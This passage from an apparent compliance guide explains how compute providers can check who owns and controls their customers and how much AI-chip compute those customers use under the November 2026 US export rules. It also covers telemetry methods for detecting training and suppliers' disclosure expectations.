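Those records are often hard to get. *Verifying Beneficial Owners in the EU*, from Moody's, explains that commercial registers show a company's immediate shareholders, which may themselves be companies. Moody's sells ownership data, so it has an interest in pointing this out. EU countries also keep registers of beneficial owners, but in November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened them to the public. Authorities and firms with anti-money-laundering duties still have full access, while others must show a legitimate interest. Compute providers generally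 don't have those duties, so they may have to argue for access, buy the data or rely on the customer's own papers.

#### Why a 25 percent cut-off can miss the person in control

Most ownership forms have a cut-off, since listing every shareholder of a large company would be pointless. The usual cut-off, 25 percent, comes from banking. US banks must identify each individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). They must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the customer. The 2024 proposal also used 25 percent, but it counted any individual with "substantial control" as a beneficial owner as well.

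Companies that sell GPUs have adopted the 25% ownership threshold. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC*, an online questionnaire for buyers, lists "Anyone holding 25% or more" under beneficial ownership. The company estimates that the form takes about 15 minutes to complete.

A hypothetical Singaporean company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s illustrates what such a cut-off can miss. Its staff own 40 percent of it, and none of them has more than 5 percent. A holding company registered in the British Virgin Islands owns the other 60 percent. An investor living in Shanghai owns 40 percent of the holding company, and investors in Tokyo and London own 30 percent each. Under a shareholders' agreement, the Shanghai investor appoints three of the holding company's five directors.

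Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives each investor's share of the customer:

Shanghai: 40% × 60% = 24%

Tokyo and London: 30% × 60% = 18% each

No individual reaches 25 percent. Yet the Shanghai investor chooses most of the holding company's board, and the holding company can outvote everyone else at the customer. Different tests give different results:

| Test | Result for this customer |
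|---|---|
| 25 percent of ownership, with no question about control | Identifies nobody |
| US bank rule | Identifies one senior manager, probably the chief executive in Singapore |
| 2024 proposal | Should identify the Shanghai investor, because of substantial control |
| Ownership or control, as in the November 2026 rule | Identifies the Shanghai investor |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Depends on where the holding company has its headquarters |

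A holding company registered in the British Virgin Islands may have its headquarters elsewhere, because such companies often have no staff there. If the investor runs the holding company from an office in Shanghai, BIS could well conclude that its headquarters are in China, which would put the customer's 15,832,000 TPP over the licensing threshold. If the directors run it from Singapore, the chips might not count toward the threshold, but the provider would still have to mention the Shanghai investor when its supplier asked about ownership and control. The provider should therefore ask where the holding company's senior managers work as well as where it is registered.

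Longer ownership chains make the cut-off less reliable. If someone owns 51 percent of a company, which owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of the customer, that person controls all three. But multiplying the stakes gives them only 13.3 percent of the customer.

Lowering the cut-off to 10 percent would catch both of these people, but not someone who owns no shares and controls a company through a loan agreement or a right to appoint directors. A provider would do better to keep a percentage cut-off for its general list of owners and ask separately whether anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owns any part of the company, however small, or controls it, directly or indirectly.

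Taken literally, that question covers even someone in Beijing who owns a single share. The November rule, as quoted by National Law Review, refers to customers "subject to direct or indirect ownership or control", which suggests more than a trivial holding but gives no figure. For a listed company, a provider could reasonably ask only about large shareholders whose stakes are already public, but it has little excuse not to ask about every shareholder in a private company that has a dozen.

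### Searching the US lists

The provider should then search the US government's Consolidated Screening List for every name it has collected, including parents, owners and whoever signs the contract. This list combines several others, including BIS's Entity List and the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), who are people and companies under US sanctions. Mondaq's *Old Rule, New Risk* advises companies to search for aliases and names in other languages too, because searching only for English names can miss people and companies in higher-risk markets.

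Searching sanctions lists for a customer's name will not flag an unlisted company that belongs to a listed one. Under the "50% Rule" of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), US businesses may not deal with a company if sanctioned parties together own half or more of it, even if the company itself is unlisted. In 2023 Microsoft paid a penalty to OFAC after its screening failed to identify such companies. The rule covers services as well as goods, so an American compute provider already has to check who owns its customers, wherever its data centers are.

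#### What the Affiliates Rule would add

BIS adopted a similar test for export controls, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary did not become subject to the Entity List just because its parent was on it. The rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. It covered owners on the Entity List, BIS's list of military end users, and parts of the SDN list. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had designed the standard to match Treasury practice and so limit the extra burden on business.

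This 50 percent is a share of ownership, not the share of a data center's compute that matters under section 744.23. The Affiliates Rule applies it to one company at a time along the ownership chain, instead of multiplying stakes as above. Suppose two Entity List companies owned 30 and 20 percent of the holding company in the example. Multiplying would give them 18 and 12 percent of the customer, or 30 percent in total. Under the Affiliates Rule, their combined 50 percent would make the holding company restricted. Its entire 60 percent stake in the customer would then count, so the customer would be restricted too.

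If the two listed companies were subject to different restrictions, the strictest would apply, even if it came from the owner with the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Control without ownership would not meet this test, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains, so the test would not cover the Shanghai investor in the original example even if that person were on the Entity List.

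The Affiliates Rule would still cover some companies that a headquarters check misses. The Entity List includes companies outside China and the other D:5 countries, and their subsidiaries may have no connection with any restricted country. The rule would most directly affect suppliers that ship hardware to a provider owned by listed companies. Its effect on a company that only rents chips is less clear, because BIS has traditionally treated renting as a service.

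The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year, through 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on exporting rare earth minerals. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS published an extension through 10 January 2027 on the day the suspension was due to end. BIS has not changed the rule, which will return automatically unless BIS acts again.

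Lawyers disagree about whether one part of the rule still applies during the suspension. The rule added red flag 29, which covers cases where a supplier knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign company but not how much. The supplier must then find out or apply for a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) states that this duty applies despite the suspension. But the same article describes the suspension as covering changes to Part 732 of the EAR, which contains the red flags, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. A provider loses little by investigating such an owner anyway, because it may need the answer for sanctions purposes and will certainly need it if the rule returns.

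### What the customer will do, and for whom

BIS suggests that a supplier ask whether its customer will use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent them out. A compute provider can likewise ask whether the customer will use the compute for its own work, resell it, or train or supply models for someone else. It can then check whether the answer fits the customer's business. For example, a game studio could plausibly need 50 chips to generate artwork, but if it wants 700, the provider should ask what they are for.

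For customers that rent out chips, the 2025 guidance recommended a signed attestation that they are not providing access "for training AI models on behalf of" parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Providers that still use this wording should replace it because it covers only training. A customer could sign it truthfully while renting chips to a Chinese company that uses them only to run a finished model. Under the November rule, that company's access counts toward the threshold unless the recommender exclusion applies.

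A better attestation would cover all access by restricted-country companies, directly or through someone else, and any models trained for them or supplied to them. It should also require the customer to impose the same terms on its own clients, much as BIS recommends that chip buyers pass EAR requirements on to their clients. BIS wants a named person to sign, with a title and contact details, and Edgevana requires a signer who can legally certify the answers.

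The attestation is useful even though a dishonest customer can sign it falsely. A false statement is a clear breach of contract if the provider later discovers it, and an honest customer may realize while reading the attestation that one of its clients is a problem. BIS also advises suppliers that a customer's unwillingness to attest may be a red flag.

A provider needs more than a promise from its resellers, because it doesn't deal directly with their customers. The 2024 proposal would have made each US provider ensure that its foreign resellers ran identity checks. The provider would have had to give Commerce a reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a failure, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. A neocloud could put similar terms in its reseller contracts today, including a right to know who the reseller's largest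 customers are.

### What suppliers will check about the data center itself

A compute provider is also a customer of its chip supplier, which will probably apply the 2025 guidance to it. One red flag is a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered, because those chips may be going somewhere else.

BIS also told suppliers to give extra scrutiny to data centers able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, because these sites could give companies from restricted countries enough compute to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If an eight-chip server uses roughly 10 kilowatts, 10 megawatts would run about 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Their combined 126,656,000 TPP is more than ten times the November threshold.

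Since November, a supplier that doesn't check small sites risks missing customers that trigger the license requirement. The power figure still helps a supplier decide which sites to check most closely, and a provider should have its electricity contract ready in case a supplier asks for it. BIS recommends getting a written attestation from the data center about its infrastructure, preferably backed by a site visit or an independent audit.

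### The Customer Identification Program that Commerce proposed

The 2024 proposal would have required every US cloud provider to maintain a written Customer Identification Program describing how it collected, verified and protected information about its customers. This requirement depended on the provider's nationality, whereas section 744.24 depends on the data center's location. The November rule does not address a Chinese company renting 10,000 chips in Texas. The proposal would have required that company to identify itself, although the program alone would not have stopped it from renting the chips.

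Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. The program also had to specify when the provider would refuse an account because verification had failed, how far it would restrict or monitor an account while it kept trying to verify the customer, and when it would close one. Without such rules, these decisions could fall to a salesperson with a large order waiting.

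The proposal would have exempted accounts where the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. But the provider would first have had to establish that they were, so it would have had to ask American customers about their owners too.

Providers would have had to keep the information they collected, the results of their checks and an explanation of how they resolved any discrepancies. They would have had to protect these records from unauthorized access and keep them for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years. A provider whose answers support a supplier's decision to ship would be wise to keep its records for five years too.

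Each provider would also have certified its program to Commerce every year, stating how many customers it had, who its foreign resellers were, how many foreign accounts had holders it had not verified, and when it would cut off each of those accounts. Commerce could have inspected the program and requested an audit.

A provider could have avoided most of these duties by running an approved program to deter abuse. It would have had to detect and respond to suspicious behavior, train its staff and get approval from its board or a senior manager. Commerce would also have considered whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared data with other providers. The exemption did not cover the proposal's separate reports on foreign customers training large AI models, and Commerce could revoke it at any time. The exemption made sense for a measure aimed at hackers, because their behavior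 may reveal them even if their identity documents don't. It would be a poor model for export controls, because a Chinese-owned company training an ordinary language model may do nothing suspicious.

#### Costs, objections and legal status

In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned technology companies that the proposal was "potentially burdensome" and resembled the rules for banks. They noted that its broad definition of IaaS would have included content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their readers), proxy services and services that look up internet addresses. They added that companies had until 29 April 2024 to comment on matters including audits and government approval of identification programs.

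The objection about breadth seems right. The definition included free trials, and providers would have had to collect the same minimum information from someone renting one ordinary server for an afternoon as from a company renting 1,000 GPUs. Collecting and reviewing it would have been especially expensive for providers with many small customers, and much of that work would have had nothing to do with AI chips.

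A neocloud could reduce this cost by asking every customer about its headquarters, owners and controllers, but verifying the answers with documents only for customers renting more than a certain amount of compute, such as a tenth of the November threshold (about 76 H100s). It would still need to ask everyone, because the supplier's question covers small customers too. It would also have to combine accounts with the same owner or payment details.

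The proposal appears never to have been finalized. AGORA listed it as proposed and not enacted in March 2025, and a year later the article in Issues in Science and Technology still described cloud providers as having no binding duty to verify customers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders the proposal was meant to carry out. The identity checks came from the older Executive Order 13984, so the revocation alone does not prevent Commerce from returning to them.

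### When to repeat the check

In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to collect the same ownership information each time an existing corporate customer opened another account, and in November it proposed making this permanent. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change because the repetition had "little value" and annoyed customers. A compute provider can likewise skip collecting ownership papers again when a customer starts a second project, as long as it adds the new chips to the customer's total.

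A change of owner is more urgent. The Norwegian insurer in the earlier example rents 1,200 H100s, none of which count toward the threshold. If a company in Shanghai bought the insurer, the chips' combined 18,998,400 TPP would count from the day the sale closed. The 2024 proposal would have required customers to report new beneficial owners, and providers to confirm periodically that their customer information was still accurate. For a large customer, a report after the sale would come too late. The contract should require the customer to give notice before a sale closes and to report any plan to move the parent's headquarters. It should also let the provider suspend access if the provider needs a license.

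Changes in use are harder to notice because the customer's name and owners stay the same. A contractor might take on its first client in Beijing, or an online shop might stop qualifying for the recommender exclusion. The provider should require customers to report such changes. It should also ask about use again whenever they renew a contract or request different hardware or network connections.

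Sudden growth is the easiest change to catch, because the provider allocates the chips and can hold an order until it has finished checking. It could hold any order that would take its restricted-country customers' combined total past 80 percent of the threshold, or about 606 H100s. It should also review a customer that goes from 20 chips to 600 in a month, whatever its nationality, since that customer may have begun reselling compute or working for someone else. For customers that never trigger a review, an annual check would pick up changes they forgot to report. The best time for this check is shortly before the provider orders more chips, when its supplier will want current answers.

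## Measuring how much compute a customer uses and whether it trains models

Ownership papers show who rents the chips but not what the chips are used for. In the example with two sites, the Singaporean contractor had no Chinese owner, and its 100 H100s counted toward the export threshold only because it was training a model for a company in Beijing. The contractor's signed statement would have revealed this only if the contractor was honest. A customer with thousands of chips could do much more on someone else's behalf, so a provider should also compare its large customers' stated plans with records of what they did.

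Providers already have many of these records, because they need them for billing and maintenance:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated | The customer's aggregate TPP, which the November 2026 threshold limits | Whether the customer uses them |
| Chip-hours billed | The most operations the customer could have performed | Whether it ran one large job or many small ones |
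| Network layout | Whether the chips could work together on one large model | Whether they did |
| Power draw | How hard the chips work, and in what rhythm | Which model they work on, and for whom |

A provider has usually also spoken to a large customer before renting to it. In a December 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan wrote that anyone wanting more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider because chips were scarce. They added that customers don't usually share an AI chip, so the readings from one chip generally describe one customer's work.

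### The scheme that Egan and Heim proposed

Egan and Heim worked out how compute providers could run the KYC checks that Microsoft had already called for on users of advanced AI. Their scheme starts from a threshold in total operations, the number of calculations a customer's chips perform over a project, whereas TPP measures only speed.

They suggested initially setting the threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two large models of the time. The government would review it regularly with industry. The threshold might have to fall if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, and it could rise if society became better at managing the risks of such models.

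Each provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the KYC checks would lose access. The provider would keep records of the above-threshold compute it supplied or refused, and would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The profile might include companies on the Entity List, unclear sources of funding, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, and requests for far more compute than leading models need.

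Government officials also have to be able to use these reports. Egan and Heim worried that cloud companies would know much more about the technology than the officials overseeing them, so they proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department. The government could order a provider to stop serving a customer, spot-check large customers itself, and reward employees who reported violations.

They expected the warnings to work well because few customers would be near the threshold. Most would use very little compute, while the few developers of leading models would use far more than the threshold. This is plausible for a threshold at the level of GPT-4, but less so for the November 2026 threshold, because a mid-sized AI company or a university might well rent around 758 H100s.

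A running total can also make a customer's project look larger than it is. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run itself, because developers experiment and refine as they go.

### Controlling chips and controlling access to them

In their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan expanded on the point that a provider, unlike a chip seller, can cut off a customer at any time. A government that controls chips can decide which country and buyer they go to initially, but has no direct control over their resale or use. A cloud provider can refuse customers in particular countries, keep verifying who its users are, and judge the scale of a project from the compute it uses.

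The comparison is slightly too favorable to the cloud on end use, because the amount of compute a customer uses may not distinguish a drug company from a weapons laboratory.

Heim and Egan recommended that BIS deny above-threshold compute to companies of concern, such as those on the Entity List, rather than cut Chinese companies off from cloud compute altogether. They argued that a wider ban would cost US providers business and encourage China to develop its own capabilities. They were open to wider restrictions if new models turned out to pose significant risks, since providers could apply such restrictions quickly.

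In November 2026 BIS chose a much lower limit and applied it to every restricted-country company, whether or not it was on a list. The rule makes some use of the control over access that Heim and Egan described, because an operator must get a license before taking on customers that would put it over the limit.

### The 2024 proposal's reports on training runs

Separately from its Customer Identification Program, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to report large training runs. Section 7.308, which AGORA reproduces, covered any deal made by or for a foreign person that might lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, such as one that could find vulnerabilities in software. The requirement would have applied to customers from any foreign country, including British laboratories as well as Chinese ones.

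Commerce did not define "large" in the proposal, but planned to set the technical conditions later. According to the Federal Register text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), these conditions might include a specified amount of pre-training compute. Executive Order 14110, which called for the reports, had used 10^26 operations as its initial figure, and Heim and Egan supported that number as a starting point.

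A provider would have had 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from when it learned of it. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to report to its US provider, which then had to file the report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Each report would have covered:

- the customer, its beneficial owners, its addresses and its means of payment
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
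- the expected start and completion dates
- the main type of AI chip
- practices for protecting the trained model's weights, and any serious security incidents in the previous four years

A provider could take the chip type from its own records and estimate the number of operations from the contract. It would have had to ask the customer for most of the other information, particularly about security practices.

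In one of the proposal's examples, a US company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. The US company would have had to report this even though training had not begun. In another example, a project becomes reportable partway through, when new results suggest that the model will be more capable than planned.

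The duty would probably have missed many data centers that American companies run abroad, because Commerce did not count foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies as US providers. The duty also has a weaker legal basis than the identity checks, because it came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked.

### What 758 chips can do

The November 2026 threshold and the 10^26 figure measure different things, but a provider can convert one into the other by making a few assumptions. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15, which is half its rate on 8-bit numbers. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Heim and Egan assumed 40 percent utilization, meaning that the chips perform 40 percent of the operations they could. For 758 H100s, just over the threshold, this gives:

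758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second

Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so in that time the chips would perform:

(3.0 × 10^17) × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

At this speed, the 758 H100s would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. Heim and Egan calculate that reaching it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, about 63 times as many, and cost $350 million or more at $5 per chip-hour. At the same price, using 758 chips for 90 days would cost about $8.2 million.

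A customer that trained with 8-bit numbers could go up to twice as fast and might need only a little over five years. Some developers do this, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a large language model from Inflection AI as an example. A provider that doesn't know which format its customer uses could therefore misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two. Its figure for TPP would still be right, because an H100 has the same TPP in both formats.

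The two limits catch different customers. In the table below, a US company runs all the data centers directly, and the training limit is 10^26 operations:

| Customer's project | Does it exceed the November 2026 threshold? | Would the 2024 proposal have required a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing company runs a finished chatbot on 1,000 H100s in Norway | Yes | No, because it trains nothing |
| Beijing company trains small models on the same chips for a year | Yes | No, because even a single year-long run would reach only about 1.2 × 10^25 |
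| Norwegian company trains one model on 50,000 H100s in Norway for 60 days | No, because it is not a restricted-country company | Yes |
| Beijing company trains that model in Texas | No, because the chips are in the United States | Yes |

The chip limit is easier to apply because a provider knows how many chips it is about to allocate, but can only estimate how long a training run will last and how efficiently the customer will work. Unlike a limit on training, the chip limit also covers running finished models.

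A limit on training compute targets the most capable models and does not affect most customers. But Egan and Heim acknowledged that some models needing little compute already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss them. A much lower training limit would catch some projects that the November chip limit does not. For example, 757 H100s, one fewer than needed to exceed the chip limit, could perform 10^24 operations in about 39 days.

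### Telling training from inference

To apply a training limit, a provider has to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). In training, the chips run the model on data (the forward pass), calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training a model on text therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as running it on the same text.

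Network traffic also differs between serving a model and training one. According to Heim and Egan, a company that serves a model to the public constantly exchanges data with many internet addresses, and its chips may be less busy at night. In a large training run, most traffic stays inside the cluster, where thousands of synchronized chips share updates at regular intervals. Heim and Egan thought providers could recognize runs above 10^26 operations with high accuracy, partly because so few companies could pay for them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which they wrote with six colleagues, rated it "likely feasible" to detect large-scale pre-training and inference.

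#### How accurate the methods are

Experiments in 2026 tested this on much smaller jobs. Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, and built a classifier to distinguish model training from everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time. When they left one kind of chip out of the classifier's training data, it still correctly classified more than 99 percent of undisguised work on that chip.

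The classifier is accurate enough to justify questioning a customer, but not cutting them off. It detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If a provider had 1,000 jobs and ten were training, it would flag those ten and about 30 others, so three in four flags would be wrong. To reduce false flags, the provider could require a higher probability before flagging a job, but it would then miss more training.

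A customer might also try to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 types of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Its accuracy averaged 92.2 percent against types it had not seen. Its accuracy was lowest, at 43 to 87 percent, when the person designing the disguise had studied how the classifier worked. But it detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips in one server. That result is more relevant to a provider, since a customer near the export threshold uses hundreds of chips.

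#### Who takes the readings

A provider checking a customer can generally trust these readings, because it controls the machine that reports them. But the provider could forge readings or replay old ones, so a government or supplier checking the provider would need chips with tamper-resistant reporting to rely on Rahman and Tajdari's method.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power use from outside the chip by clamping a probe around the power supply cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the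 time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent, but Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so that result is a less independent test. They used only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every chip measured this way.

A meter on the whole site would be much simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rise and fall in power use as chips repeat the training cycle together. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, using two power readings a second. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests,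 the disguise also increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on a real site with many customers, where the meter would record their combined power use.

#### What a provider can do with the result

A provider can't leave a restricted-country company's chips out of the total just because the company isn't training anything. These methods also can't confirm that a customer qualifies for the recommender-system exclusion, because developers train recommender systems too, and the classifiers don't identify what kind of model a customer is training or who will receive it.

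These measurements are more useful for checking what a customer has said. If a customer said it would only run a chatbot, but the measurements show a week of continuous training on its chips, the provider should ask what it is training and for whom. The customer may have an ordinary reason, such as adapting the chatbot to a new language.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers use more compute at inference and adapt finished models more often. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model generates many answers and then learns from their scores. *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies power monitoring as a speculative way to oversee inference. Data centers have the meters, but the study found no vendor that sells energy accounting for individual requests.

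### Customers who use several providers

A restricted-country company could stay under the threshold at each of several unconnected providers and still have more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, because section 744.24, as worded, applies to one data center, or one group of linked data centers, at a time. A limit on training has a similar weakness, because when a training project is split among providers, each sees only its own part.

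Splitting one large training run this way is difficult because the chips have to exchange updates quickly, and connections between providers are much slower than those inside a cluster. Inference and small training jobs are much easier to divide. The problem is therefore more serious for the November rule, which counts all of these workloads, than for a limit of 10^26 operations.

A provider can deal with much of this within its own business by combining related accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* goes further and recommends assuming that all of a cloud's customers may be working for a single actor. That assumption suits a treaty inspector who distrusts the operator, but it would be impractical for an ordinary provider with thousands of customers.

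Providers would have to compare records to find customers who split their computing among them. Heim and Egan suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. Providers could limit the comparison to customers approaching the threshold. The method would work only if both providers had identified the customer properly. For example, two subsidiaries with different names would not match unless the lists also included their parent companies or beneficial owners.

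Egan and Heim noted that US antitrust authorities had accepted well-designed sharing of cyber threat information, and they asked for similar guidance on compute.

Heim and Egan proposed that Commerce collect figures every six months on how much compute US providers had contracted to each region, including compute below the threshold. A sharp rise in orders from China could mean that a developer was splitting up a large project, or that Chinese companies were renting chips for small jobs to free their own chips for training. Officials could use the regional totals to decide where to look, though the totals would not identify the customer.

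Accurate classification would also help authorities detect training split across providers. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that authorities can do this if each provider can recognize training on its own chips. The government could then start with customers that appeared to be training at several providers at once, which would leave it fewer records to compare.

### Protecting customers' data

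A developer might leave a provider that inspected its model and data, which may be its most valuable property. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to rely on chip-hours, cluster type and network layout, without reading code or data. Providers still have these records when a customer uses confidential computing, because they allocate the chips and bill for them.

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because the readings exclude code, weights and training data. This is reasonable for readings taken once a second, but more detailed measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to work out a model's design and weights. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded power ten million times a second but found that keeping only one reading in 256 hardly affected accuracy, so a provider or inspector could discard most of the detail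 and still recognize training.

A customer could also supply the evidence itself. Egan and Heim mention "proof of training", in which a customer demonstrates, without showing the provider its data, that its compute went into a particular training run. They describe this as a possibility that still needs research. For now, a provider that sees an unexpected pattern can ask the customer to explain it and check the explanation against the contract and the number of chips.

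Even coarse usage records are commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to work out when a developer began training its next model. A provider should limit which employees can see them and tell customers in the contract what it records. It will need to keep monthly totals to answer its supplier's questions and support any later audit, but it can usually delete the second-by-second readings once it has resolved any questions about them.

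## What to disclose to suppliers, governments and the public

A compute provider that knows who its customers are and how many chips they use has to decide how much of this to disclose. Its chip supplier needs enough information to judge whether a shipment requires a license. The US government gets most of its information from license applications and reports, which suppliers usually file. The public gets only what the provider chooses to publish, because the US export rules described here do not require a KYC declaration.

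### What a chip supplier needs to see

Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) expects suppliers to ask about a data center's customer checks, but lawyers disagree about whether a copy of the screening policy would be enough. A data center can avoid that argument by handing over both its procedures and what they found:

- its written KYC procedures, with the date of the last change
- whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer
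- the aggregate TPP that each restricted-country company can use across linked sites, and the combined total
- the largest restricted-country customer's share of all the compute at each site
- any customers that train or supply models for restricted-country companies
- signed contracts that will change these figures once they start
- the name, title and signature of the person answering, and the date

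The supplier needs to know about future contracts because the license requirement also covers access that the data center "will provide". If a Chinese customer's contract starts in March, a supplier shipping in January has to take it into account.

A supplier also has its own reason to ask whether a customer trains AI models for other companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a May 2025 BIS warning to foreign companies that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. If the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, BIS might add the company that trained it to the Entity List. A supplier would then generally need a license to sell that company anything.

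#### Whether to give customers' names

A data center may not want to give its supplier a full customer list, since the supplier probably sells to its competitors too. It could replace the names with numbers and keep the key in case BIS asks for it. But then the supplier couldn't check the customers against what it already knows. If the supplier's sales staff saw the names, they might recognize a customer as part of a Chinese group when the data center's records show only a holding company in Singapore.

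A reasonable compromise is to name every customer that has an owner or controller in Macau or a D:5 country, or that works for a restricted-country company, and to identify the rest only by number. The supplier could ask its outside lawyers to inspect the full list and keep it from the sales staff.

A data center's agreements with its customers must let it disclose their details to its supplier. Its agreement with the supplier should limit who can see that information, but must let the supplier give it to BIS, which expects suppliers to be able to produce it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing offtake contracts, in which customers commit in advance to renting capacity, may not give operators the information or protection they need.

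#### When a customer will not answer

If a customer declines to identify its owners, telling the supplier doesn't solve the data center's problem. The law firm Steptoe, in *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), reads the rule as creating a red flag whether the missing information should have come from the data center or the final user. That red flag can mean that the data center, the supplier or both have "knowledge."

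The data center should therefore keep asking, and meanwhile count the customer's chips as if a restricted-country company were using them. If the total stays under 12,000,000 TPP, the supplier knows that this customer alone can't have pushed the data center over the threshold, but it still has to decide whether that resolves the red flag.

Guessing would be worse than leaving the answer blank. Section 764.2(g) of the EAR prohibits making false statements to BIS, either directly or through someone else. A data center that knowingly gives its supplier a false customer total to get chips could itself break this rule, even if the supplier handles all the paperwork.

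### The conditions that Nvidia and its sellers reportedly set

Suppliers can ask for more than the law requires. In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026), Nvidia's sales and regional teams passed on the condition without written notice, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

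Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, which draws on the news agency AFP, reports that five people with knowledge of the matter said the condition applied only to future contracts. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* reports that Nvidia introduced the condition in the summer, and that two sources said it applied worldwide.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this to AFP. It replied that Washington has long wanted cloud providers around the world to use US technology and compete for customers in every market, which is hard to reconcile with a limit on Chinese business. According to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, CNBC reported later in November that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than 50 percent of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Two news organizations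 have described a limit at about half, so Nvidia probably did set one, though its exact terms are much less certain.

#### Half of what?

The accounts differ on what a provider has to measure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* refers to services, TechRadar to both revenue and services, and CNBC to GPUs. This can change the result. Suppose a provider has 1,000 H100s, which it rents out at $2 an hour, and 1,000 B200s, at $4 an hour. Chinese customers rent 900 of the B200s, and other customers rent everything else. The Chinese share is then:

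By number of GPUs: 900 ÷ 2,000 = 45%

By revenue: $3,600 ÷ $6,000 = 60%

By TPP: 32,400,000 ÷ 51,832,000 = 62.5%

This provider would meet the condition if Nvidia counts GPUs but fail it if Nvidia counts revenue. With nothing in writing, the provider would also have to ask whether Nvidia considers a Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company "Chinese", and whether Nvidia assesses one site or the whole business.

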